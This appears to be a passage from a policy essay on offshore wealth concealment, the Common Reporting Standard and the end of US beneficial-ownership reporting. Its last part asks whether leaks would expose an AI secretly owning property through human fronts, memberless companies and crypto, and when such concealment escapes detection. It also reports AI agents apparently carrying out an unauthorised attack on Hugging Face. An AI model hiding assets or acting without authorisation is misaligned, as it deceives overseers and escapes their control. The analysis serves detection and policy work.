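The system works best on accounts that people hold in their own names. Some tax offices told the Observatory that they could match 82 to 96 per cent of those accounts to a taxpayer. Tax offices in Denmark and Britain could match only 60 per cent of passive companies and other entities to their true owners. In a sample of 16 countries, entities held 3 per cent of the accounts but 48 per cent of the money.

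### The gaps in the standard

Active entities held about half of all the money that entities kept in those 16 countries, and banks do not have to report who owns them. Many of these entities run real businesses. But the client first declares whether an entity is active, and the bank may be reluctant to question that if it means more work or losing a customer. If the bank accepts that the surgeon's company is a consultancy, it will not report her name to Spain.

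A bank may also leave the reporting to somebody else. Using leaked account data from Cayman National's bank in the Isle of Man, Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, found that the rules excused the bank from reporting 81 per cent of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. The duty passed to smaller entities such as funds and trust companies, which may have reported it. But clients controlled some of these entities, and an evader who reports his own account has little reason to be truthful.

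Other gaps depend on where the owner claims to live or puts the money. Some countries sell citizenship for as little as $100,000. A bank that relies on the new passport may report the account to the country that issued it instead of the country where the client owes tax. Parrinello cites research by Langenmayr and Zyska, who found that deposits in tax havens attributed to countries with such schemes rose by about 50 per cent after the schemes began.

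The United States, the world's largest financial centre, never joined the Common Reporting Standard, the international system for exchanging financial account data. Its own law requires foreign banks to report their American clients, and it exchanges information through separate agreements with individual countries. Poorer countries often can't join because they must be able to send their own data securely before they receive any, and some members have chosen not to share data with them.

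### How much came into view and how much moved

Estimates of the CRS's effect range from small to very large, partly because researchers measured different things. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared deposits in havens and other countries from 2014 to 2017. They found that the CRS reduced haven deposits by 11.5 per cent and that the United States became an attractive place for deposits.

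The largest estimate comes from Denmark, where researchers used tax administration data. According to Parrinello, automatic exchange may have closed up to 70 per cent of the country's offshore tax gap. The amount of wealth held offshore did not fall. When an owner declares an account and leaves the money in it, the money is no longer hidden from the tax office, but the deposit figures stay the same. The Danish estimate is therefore consistent with the small fall in deposits.

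Denmark may be an unusually good case. The Observatory's preliminary work suggests that havens report about 40 per cent less wealth under the CRS than they hold by independent estimates. Before the reforms, owners concealed more than 90 per cent of offshore wealth from their tax authorities. If all of the missing 40 per cent were still hidden and tax offices could see the rest, the concealed share would have fallen from about 90 to 40 per cent, a reduction of about 56 per cent. This figure is rough because some of the missing wealth may be exempt or declared, and tax offices can't match every report they receive.

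Parrinello cites work by Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues in which strong enforcement in the haven raised the amount of money people brought home by up to 73 per cent, while weak enforcement had no effect.

Estimates based on bank deposits alone may also miss most of the movement. The EU Tax Observatory's page *Who owns offshore real estate* summarises an unnamed study of what investors did when one country became more secretive relative to another. They moved assets towards the more secretive country, and moved shares and bonds more than bank deposits.

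### From bank accounts into property and crypto-assets

The CRS covers money in a bank but not real estate, so a person could move wealth out of the reports by buying a London flat through a company in a tax haven. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth*, looked for such purchases in British records of property bought by foreign companies and used leaked files to learn where the companies' owners lived.

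They estimated that the CRS drove £16 billion to £19 billion into British property between 2013 and 2016, mostly before countries had begun to apply it. They thought that 24 to 27 per cent of the money leaving havens had gone into property worldwide. They reached the same broad conclusion in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (2025), but with different amounts. Parrinello gives the newer estimate as about $45 billion for Britain, or 9 per cent of the money that left havens. The earlier figure is roughly $24 billion to $29 billion at the exchange rates of those years, so the new one is at least 50 per cent higher. The percentages can't be compared directly, because the earlier one covers property worldwide and the newer one covers only Britain.

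Together, the newer figures imply that about $500 billion left the havens. Some British property purchases would have happened anyway. The EU Tax Observatory's *Offshore ownership of real estate* summarises work by Johannesen, Miethe and Weishaar, who found that offshore companies' share of the British property market was already rising rapidly from 2005.

Britain narrowed this gap in 2022 by requiring offshore companies that owned British property to name their ultimate owners in a public register. In *The End of Londongrad*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) found that property purchases by companies in tax havens then fell. Purchases fell even when they excluded the havens that Russians favoured, so sanctions probably weren't the main cause. They found no strong evidence that buyers switched to suspicious British companies. Some owners still kept their names out of the register, and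 the study could not follow money that went into other countries' property markets.

Governments are extending automatic exchange of information to property and crypto-assets. By January 2026, 50 countries had committed to exchange property information and 75 to exchange data on crypto-assets. Crypto exchanges and wallet providers will have to report their users' identities, balances and transactions. Parrinello expects the first exchanges of information in 2028, though Britain and the European Union began requiring firms to collect crypto data in January 2026. For property, governments will send only what is "readily available", so a country whose land register lists a shell company may not have the owner's name to send. There would also be nobody to report crypto-assets that someone keeps on a personal device without using a provider.

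### The United States stops collecting owners' names

While other governments were adding reporting rules, the United States dropped most of its own. The Corporate Transparency Act had required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, but FinCEN exempted American companies in an interim rule in March 2025. Mondaq's *CTA* (2026) cites FinCEN's estimate that the number of entities covered fell from 36.5 million to fewer than 20,000.

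The exemption became permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the rules and stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026).

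New York's separate law failed in stages. Holland & Knight's *New York LLC Transparency Act* (2026) explains that the version the governor signed in December 2023 would have made the owners of limited liability companies public, but an amendment removed public access in March 2024. The law also took its definitions from the federal act, so FinCEN's exemption applied to New York companies. The legislature voted to separate the two laws, but the governor vetoed the change in December 2025. Medina quotes a Brooklyn tenant advocate, who had hoped to learn who owned her clients' buildings, as saying the law "hasn't made that much of a difference".

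These changes don't remove an owner's name from his bank's or lawyer's files, and the federal register was never open to the public. But deleting the register would destroy records that an investigator could have searched, whereas a provider's file on a company is seldom destroyed. Federal lawyers acknowledged to the Supreme Court that the act remains in force, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026), so a later government could restore the reporting duty. It would have to collect the names again, though, and some of the companies would have closed.

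### What moving does to the length of a secret

A company that changes agents keeps its date of incorporation, so a researcher can still tell that it is old. A new company, however, can make long-standing concealment look recent, as William Wu's second foundation did. Suppose an owner hid money in one company from 1998, moved it to a new one in 2016 and appeared in a leak in 2021. If only the new company's file leaked, the concealment would seem to have lasted five years instead of 23.

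Sometimes exposure does end one period of concealment, and a new one begins. If the tax office had learned of the first company in 2016, that concealment would have ended after 18 years. Money the owner then hid in a second company would be a new secret, lasting five years until its exposure in 2021. The two periods would average 11.5 years, although the same person had been hiding money for almost the whole time.

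Automatic exchange changes the hazard rate more than moving the wealth does, because the tax office gets another chance to identify the owner every year. Independent chances of 60 per cent a year would leave only 6.4 per cent of owners (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) unmatched after three years, but the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a bank that has the wrong owner on file will probably send the same name next year. The CRS may therefore expose most of the owners it covers within a few years and leave the others almost as safe as before. The ten known durations of 9 to 22 years, most of which ended before 2016, would then overestimate how long concealment lasts for owners whose banks report them correctly and could greatly underestimate it for the others.

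## Whether leaks would expose an AI that owned property in secret

An AI principal is an AI system that controls assets for its own ends while humans or companies appear as the owners. No such case is publicly known. If an AI did hold property this way, banks and company agents would presumably keep files on its companies, so a leak might expose it as leaks exposed the clients of LGT and Mossack Fonseca. That hope rests on five premises:

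1. An AI principal would need record holders, such as banks, company agents and suppliers of computing power.
2. Their files would point to the AI.
3. Somebody with access to the files, or with knowledge of the arrangement, would have a reason to reveal it.
4. Exposure would come soon enough to matter.
5. Exposure would cost the AI the assets.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent. In practice, the premises depend on one another. For example, a human front who confesses can make up for a file that names the wrong person.

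### Companies run by software

Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether software can own property without a human owner. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) claimed that it already could in practice. Bitcoin lets a program do business without a bank, and an American limited liability company (LLC) could give it the legal standing to sign contracts and hold title. In Bayern's scheme, a person forms an LLC, binds it by private agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members (the LLC equivalent of shareholders).

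Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objected that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, partly because New York's statute defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answered that a definition does not override a statute's working rules, and that Virginia's statute expressly allows an LLC to begin with no members. He also argued that the scheme needs only one state's courts to accept it, because other states apply the law of the chartering state to a company's internal affairs.

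Bayern's point about definitions is persuasive, but New York's working rules dissolve an LLC that has no members, with some exceptions, so a memberless company there might not last long. He also proposes other arrangements, in which the company keeps human members who have little power to interfere with the program.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that an algorithm can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries, though some countries, such as India, require companies to have human directors. LoPucki's term "algorithmic entities" also covers companies whose human directors simply carry out an algorithm's instructions. Such directors would not be hard to find, since the offshore industry already sells the services of nominees who do as they are told. Two of these nominees were each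 listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies.

All of these arrangements still involve people who hold records. Even a memberless LLC has to name a registered agent when it forms. Bayern adds that the LLC would need to be able to hire a lawyer, or it would lose any lawsuit by default. The agent and the lawyer would each have a file, but neither file would have to include the operating agreement, which is private.

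Cryptocurrency is a better objection, because an AI that kept its money there might have no bank. But it would still need computing power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an AI can't run without it, whatever its goals. Somebody has to supply the machines and the electricity, and will usually want to be paid. Even a company that owned its machines would have bought them from someone and would have to keep them in a building. An AI principal would therefore almost certainly need record holders, though some might know only that a customer paid its bills.

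Some legislators want to rule out AI ownership altogether. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems legal personhood, according to *open letter to ohio house reps*, a post on the forum LessWrong that opposes it. The post's author thinks the bill is meant to stop developers from using companies set up by AI agents to shield themselves from liability, but argues that it would create a worse problem by also preventing the AI systems from being held liable. Such a ban would not stop a human from holding property on an AI's behalf, but it would make the AI more dependent on that person, who could reveal the arrangement.

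### What identity checks can catch

Britain now checks that the people named in its company register are real. Since 18 November 2025, directors and "people with significant control", roughly the beneficial owners, have had to verify their identities. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of live companies had complied after a year.

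The registry had verified 12.18 million appointments by then, or 85.55 per cent of those due, leaving about two million overdue, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House also says better detection stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form companies.

These checks should make it harder for an AI, or anyone else, to register a company under an invented name. They do much less to stop a real person from lending her name. She can verify her identity, and the register may still be wrong about whether she controls the company.

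The penalties so far have been light. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions for breaking the identity verification rules, and ABC Money reports that the three directors were fined between £80 and £307. One of them had verified his own identity in time but let an unverified colleague keep serving, according to Brodies' *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026). Brodies knew of no action against a person with significant control. It also notes that a director's failure to verify does not invalidate anything the director or the company has done.

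The United States no longer collects the names of American companies' owners, so an investigator there will usually have no federal record of even the front's name and will have to rely on the files of banks and lawyers.

### Whose name the file would contain

Suppose an AI that secretly owns a company pays a retired teacher in Porto to appear as the owner. The company's bank has her passport, her proof of address and her signed declaration of ownership. A reporter who found this file in a leak would have a complete record that falsely identifies her as the owner.

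Such a company could not fill in the bank's form correctly. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person, meaning a human being. LoPucki argues that a duty to disclose beneficial owners would force an algorithmic entity either to admit that no human controls it or to lie by naming one. If it named someone, investigators could ask whether that person was plausibly in control.

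That question helped expose the companies in Sergei Roldugin's name, because a cellist was unlikely to be behind such deals. But reporters looked closely at Roldugin because he was a friend of Vladimir Putin, and nobody would have that reason to look at the teacher. If her bank doubted her, it would probably look for another human. Software that infers missing owners from leaked records would not identify the AI either, because the AI would not be among the people and firms in the database.

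An AI principal may be more exposed than a human one because of its computing records. A human owner thinks in private and leaves evidence only when he writes or speaks to somebody, whereas an AI often works on machines that somebody else runs. If the supplier stores the system's inputs and outputs, its logs could include the instructions to the teacher, the plan behind them and the orders to the bank. Investigators took years to show that the Wylys directed their trustees, but with logs like these they might show an AI's control in an afternoon.

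Such logs would be useful only if the supplier had kept them. Offshore firms keep files on closed companies for decades because they may need them for billing or disputes. Computing logs are far bulkier, and a supplier may have no reason to store them that long. A leak could then expose an AI's activity from the last month without showing how it acquired a building five years earlier.

A log could also prove that an AI controlled a company without proving who the real owner was. Many people will have AI agents run businesses for them, and some owners may not look at the accounts for months. The records of such a business would look much like those of a company an AI ran for itself. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to establish that no human had set the goals or could collect the profits. That would be hard to prove, and the Swiss courts could not even establish which human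 owned the money in Roldugin's name.

Working out which AI was responsible might be harder still. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identification. Thin identification ties an AI's actions to a human, much as a bank's customer checks tie a payment to a person. Thick identification separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the right one. An AI can copy itself, split its work among the copies and delete them afterwards, and a single conversation can run on chips in several countries. The researchers open with a story in which federal agents trace a network intrusion to a household's AI assistants. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the one that approved the plan.

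If the principal were an AI, thin identification would probably lead to the teacher or to whoever's name was on the computing account. Finding the system that was actually in control would require thick identification. The name of a well-known commercial model in a log would narrow the search very little, because that model might be running thousands of tasks for other customers at the same time.

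Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. Every official act would need a digital certificate linking it to the company and, through the company, to its owners. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a summary of the proposal, adds that the company would have to disclose its beneficial owners and that any change of ownership would go on the public record.

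The certificate would make honest AI businesses much easier to trace. But an AI that wanted to own property in secret could name the teacher as the A-corp's owner, just as it could name her on a bank form. The proposal would work better against such an AI if suppliers had to refuse computing power to anyone without a certificate and somebody checked that the human owners were really in charge.

### Fewer confederates, less loyal ones

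Robert Brockman needed a helper who knew nearly everything about his arrangements, because somebody had to write the letters, instruct the banks and keep the accounts. An AI could do most of that work itself. The people it paid might each know only a small part of the arrangements, and might not know they were working for an AI.

A secret is much more likely to come out over time if many people know it. In Bradley Birkenfeld's part of UBS, one person informed in roughly 600 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret known to 100 people would have about a 96 per cent chance of coming out within 20 years, compared with about 6 per cent for a secret known to two.

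This comparison probably understates the AI's risk of exposure, since the rate comes from bankers with good salaries and careers to lose. Brockman paid Evatt Tamine well, and Tamine still signed an immunity agreement. A front paid a small fee for her signature has far less reason to protect whoever pays her.

LoPucki cites a finding from *The Puppet Masters*, a World Bank study of how corrupt officials hide stolen assets, that front men usually confess and cooperate when the police come for them. Professional service providers are less likely to do so. This is good evidence about what happens once the police have a name, but it doesn't show that fronts come forward on their own, so their willingness to confess helps most after something else has raised suspicion. A leaked file that identified only the teacher would be of little use to a reporter, but it might be enough for a detective, who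 could visit her.

What she could tell the detective is less certain. She could say that the company was not hers and show the detective the messages and payments she had received. But if the AI had used a human name with her, she would sincerely describe a human employer. The detective would then have to trace the messages to the computing supplier, so her confession and the logs would be much more useful together than either alone.

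Governments pay for some information of this kind. The American and British reward schemes, for example, offer informants a share of the tax collected. A company controlled by an AI might have hidden tax it owed, but it might also have paid in full, in which case the teacher would get no reward. She would also have to admit to signing a false declaration.

The teacher might do better by keeping the property. Bayern similarly notes that a founder who stays on as an LLC's only member could normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the gains. An AI cheated by its front has no standing to sue in its own name, whereas a human owner can sue at the risk of revealing himself. The teacher could therefore end the AI's ownership without anyone finding out that it had existed, and the AI would be free to try again with somebody else.

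Angry spouses and heirs have caused trouble for several human owners. An AI has no spouse or heirs, but its fronts do. If the teacher divorced, her husband's lawyers might claim half the company, and if she died, her children might inherit it. Either event could bring in people who had never agreed to the arrangement and had a strong interest in finding out what the company owned.

Employees of the computing supplier could also expose the AI. An engineer who noticed that a system was buying property for itself would probably have more reason to report it than a banker has to report a tax evader, because the discovery might frighten him. His employer could investigate without waiting for a leak, but might prefer to close the account and say nothing, for the same reason that LGT said nothing to its clients about Heinrich Kieber.

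### A plan of one year and a plan of twenty

The survival formula for record holders, exp(−kht), gives a rough estimate of the timing. Suppose four firms have files on the AI's company: an intermediary, a provider, a bank and a computing supplier. Suppose also that each has a 0.7 per cent chance of a leak per year, the rate estimated from Swiss banks. A one-year plan then has a 97 per cent chance of finishing before any of them leaks, and a 20-year plan has a 57 per cent chance.

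Nobody has measured a leak rate for computing suppliers, so the fourth firm's risk is a guess. The formula also counts every leak as exposing the AI, although most of the files might identify only the teacher. If one leak in four revealed the AI, its chance of staying hidden for 20 years would rise to about 87 per cent.

For the one-year plan, the delay after a leak matters more than the leak rate. Reporters who received leaked files directly usually took one to two years to publish stories. If somebody copied the bank's archive on the first day of the plan, the AI would probably have finished before the first article appeared. Most human owners have hidden wealth to keep it, so they still had something to lose when a leak came after 15 years. An AI might want property only long enough to buy something with it, and exposure in the third year would then come too late to prevent the purchase.

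Software that reads leaked files faster would shorten the delay. The Global Investigative Journalism Network describes models that search a leak for passports and identity documents, with journalists discarding the false matches. It says such tools work best on narrow tasks within an investigation that people direct. ICIJ credits its newest machine-learning tools with adding "depth and efficiency" in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, thinks AI tools both enhance and complicate investigative reporting.

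No one seems to have published figures on how much time these tools save on an offshore leak. They should help most with sorting and searching. But much of the delay comes from work that reporters still have to do, such as checking what they find, putting questions to the people named and agreeing on a publication date with other newsrooms.

A passport detector would also find the teacher's passport, which would identify the wrong owner. Tools that map ownership may be more useful. GIJN describes a project on fishing vessels in which reporters used extracted records to map which companies shared owners. A similar map of a bank's files could show that the teacher was listed as the owner of 40 unrelated companies, which might lead a reporter to question whether she really controlled them.

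In 2026, people noticed AI agents acting without authorisation much sooner than leaks had exposed offshore owners, although none of the known incidents involved hidden ownership. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after it began, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The UK AI Security Institute's tests give no comparable figure, because evaluators who run a simulation don't have to discover what happened in it.

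The speed of discovery in July is weak evidence of how soon anyone would notice an AI landlord. A probable culprit was identified nine days after the attack began, compared with 9 to 22 years for the exposed offshore owners. But an intrusion has a victim with a reason to look for whoever did it, while nobody has a reason to look into a company that pays its bank fees and property taxes on time.

### What an AI would lose

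After the leaks, many human owners reported themselves for fear of being exposed next. An AI would have no reputation or liberty of its own to protect. LoPucki thinks algorithmic entities would do best in crime because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. Leaks would therefore not prompt the disclosure of property that was still secret, unless they frightened the people acting as fronts.

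Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can affect an AI. It needs resources to pursue its goals, so a fine or confiscation sets those goals back whether or not it feels anything. Their argument assumes that the AI can respond sensibly to incentives and that the law can find the right AI to fine. If so, taking an AI's property should deter it about as well as taking a company's property deters the company.

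Exposure would not necessarily lead to confiscation. Most exposed human owners kept their property after paying what they owed. But an AI has no title of its own to defend, so if the teacher told a court that the company was not hers, the AI could not appear and claim it.

But the company would still own its assets, and a court would need a reason to take them. If LoPucki is right that an algorithm may lawfully control most kinds of company, discovering that an AI was in charge would not be reason enough. The false declaration of ownership would probably be an offence, but the teacher might only be fined and the company might keep its property. Contracts the company had already carried out would be hard to reverse, and anything the AI had bought and used up could not be recovered.

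Legislators could change this by making property forfeit when no human stands behind it. LoPucki doubts that one country could do so effectively, because a company can move to another country's law quickly and cheaply. Nearly every jurisdiction would have to adopt the rule. Software could also move the money long before a court ruled.

In Bayern's scheme for a memberless company, as Häusermann describes it in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, the company owns the AI system that runs it. A creditor who seized the company's assets could therefore end up with the AI's own machines and software, whereas a tax evader whose company is seized can still think and act. Copies of the AI might survive elsewhere, but they would need computing power too.

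An AI principal's computing supplier could therefore harm it more than a tax office could. A tax office has to prove what somebody owes and then collect it, perhaps through years of appeals, while a supplier could close an account the same day it decided the customer was not what it claimed to be. Unless the AI had somewhere else to run, it could no longer instruct the teacher or move the money, even if every building was still in the company's name.
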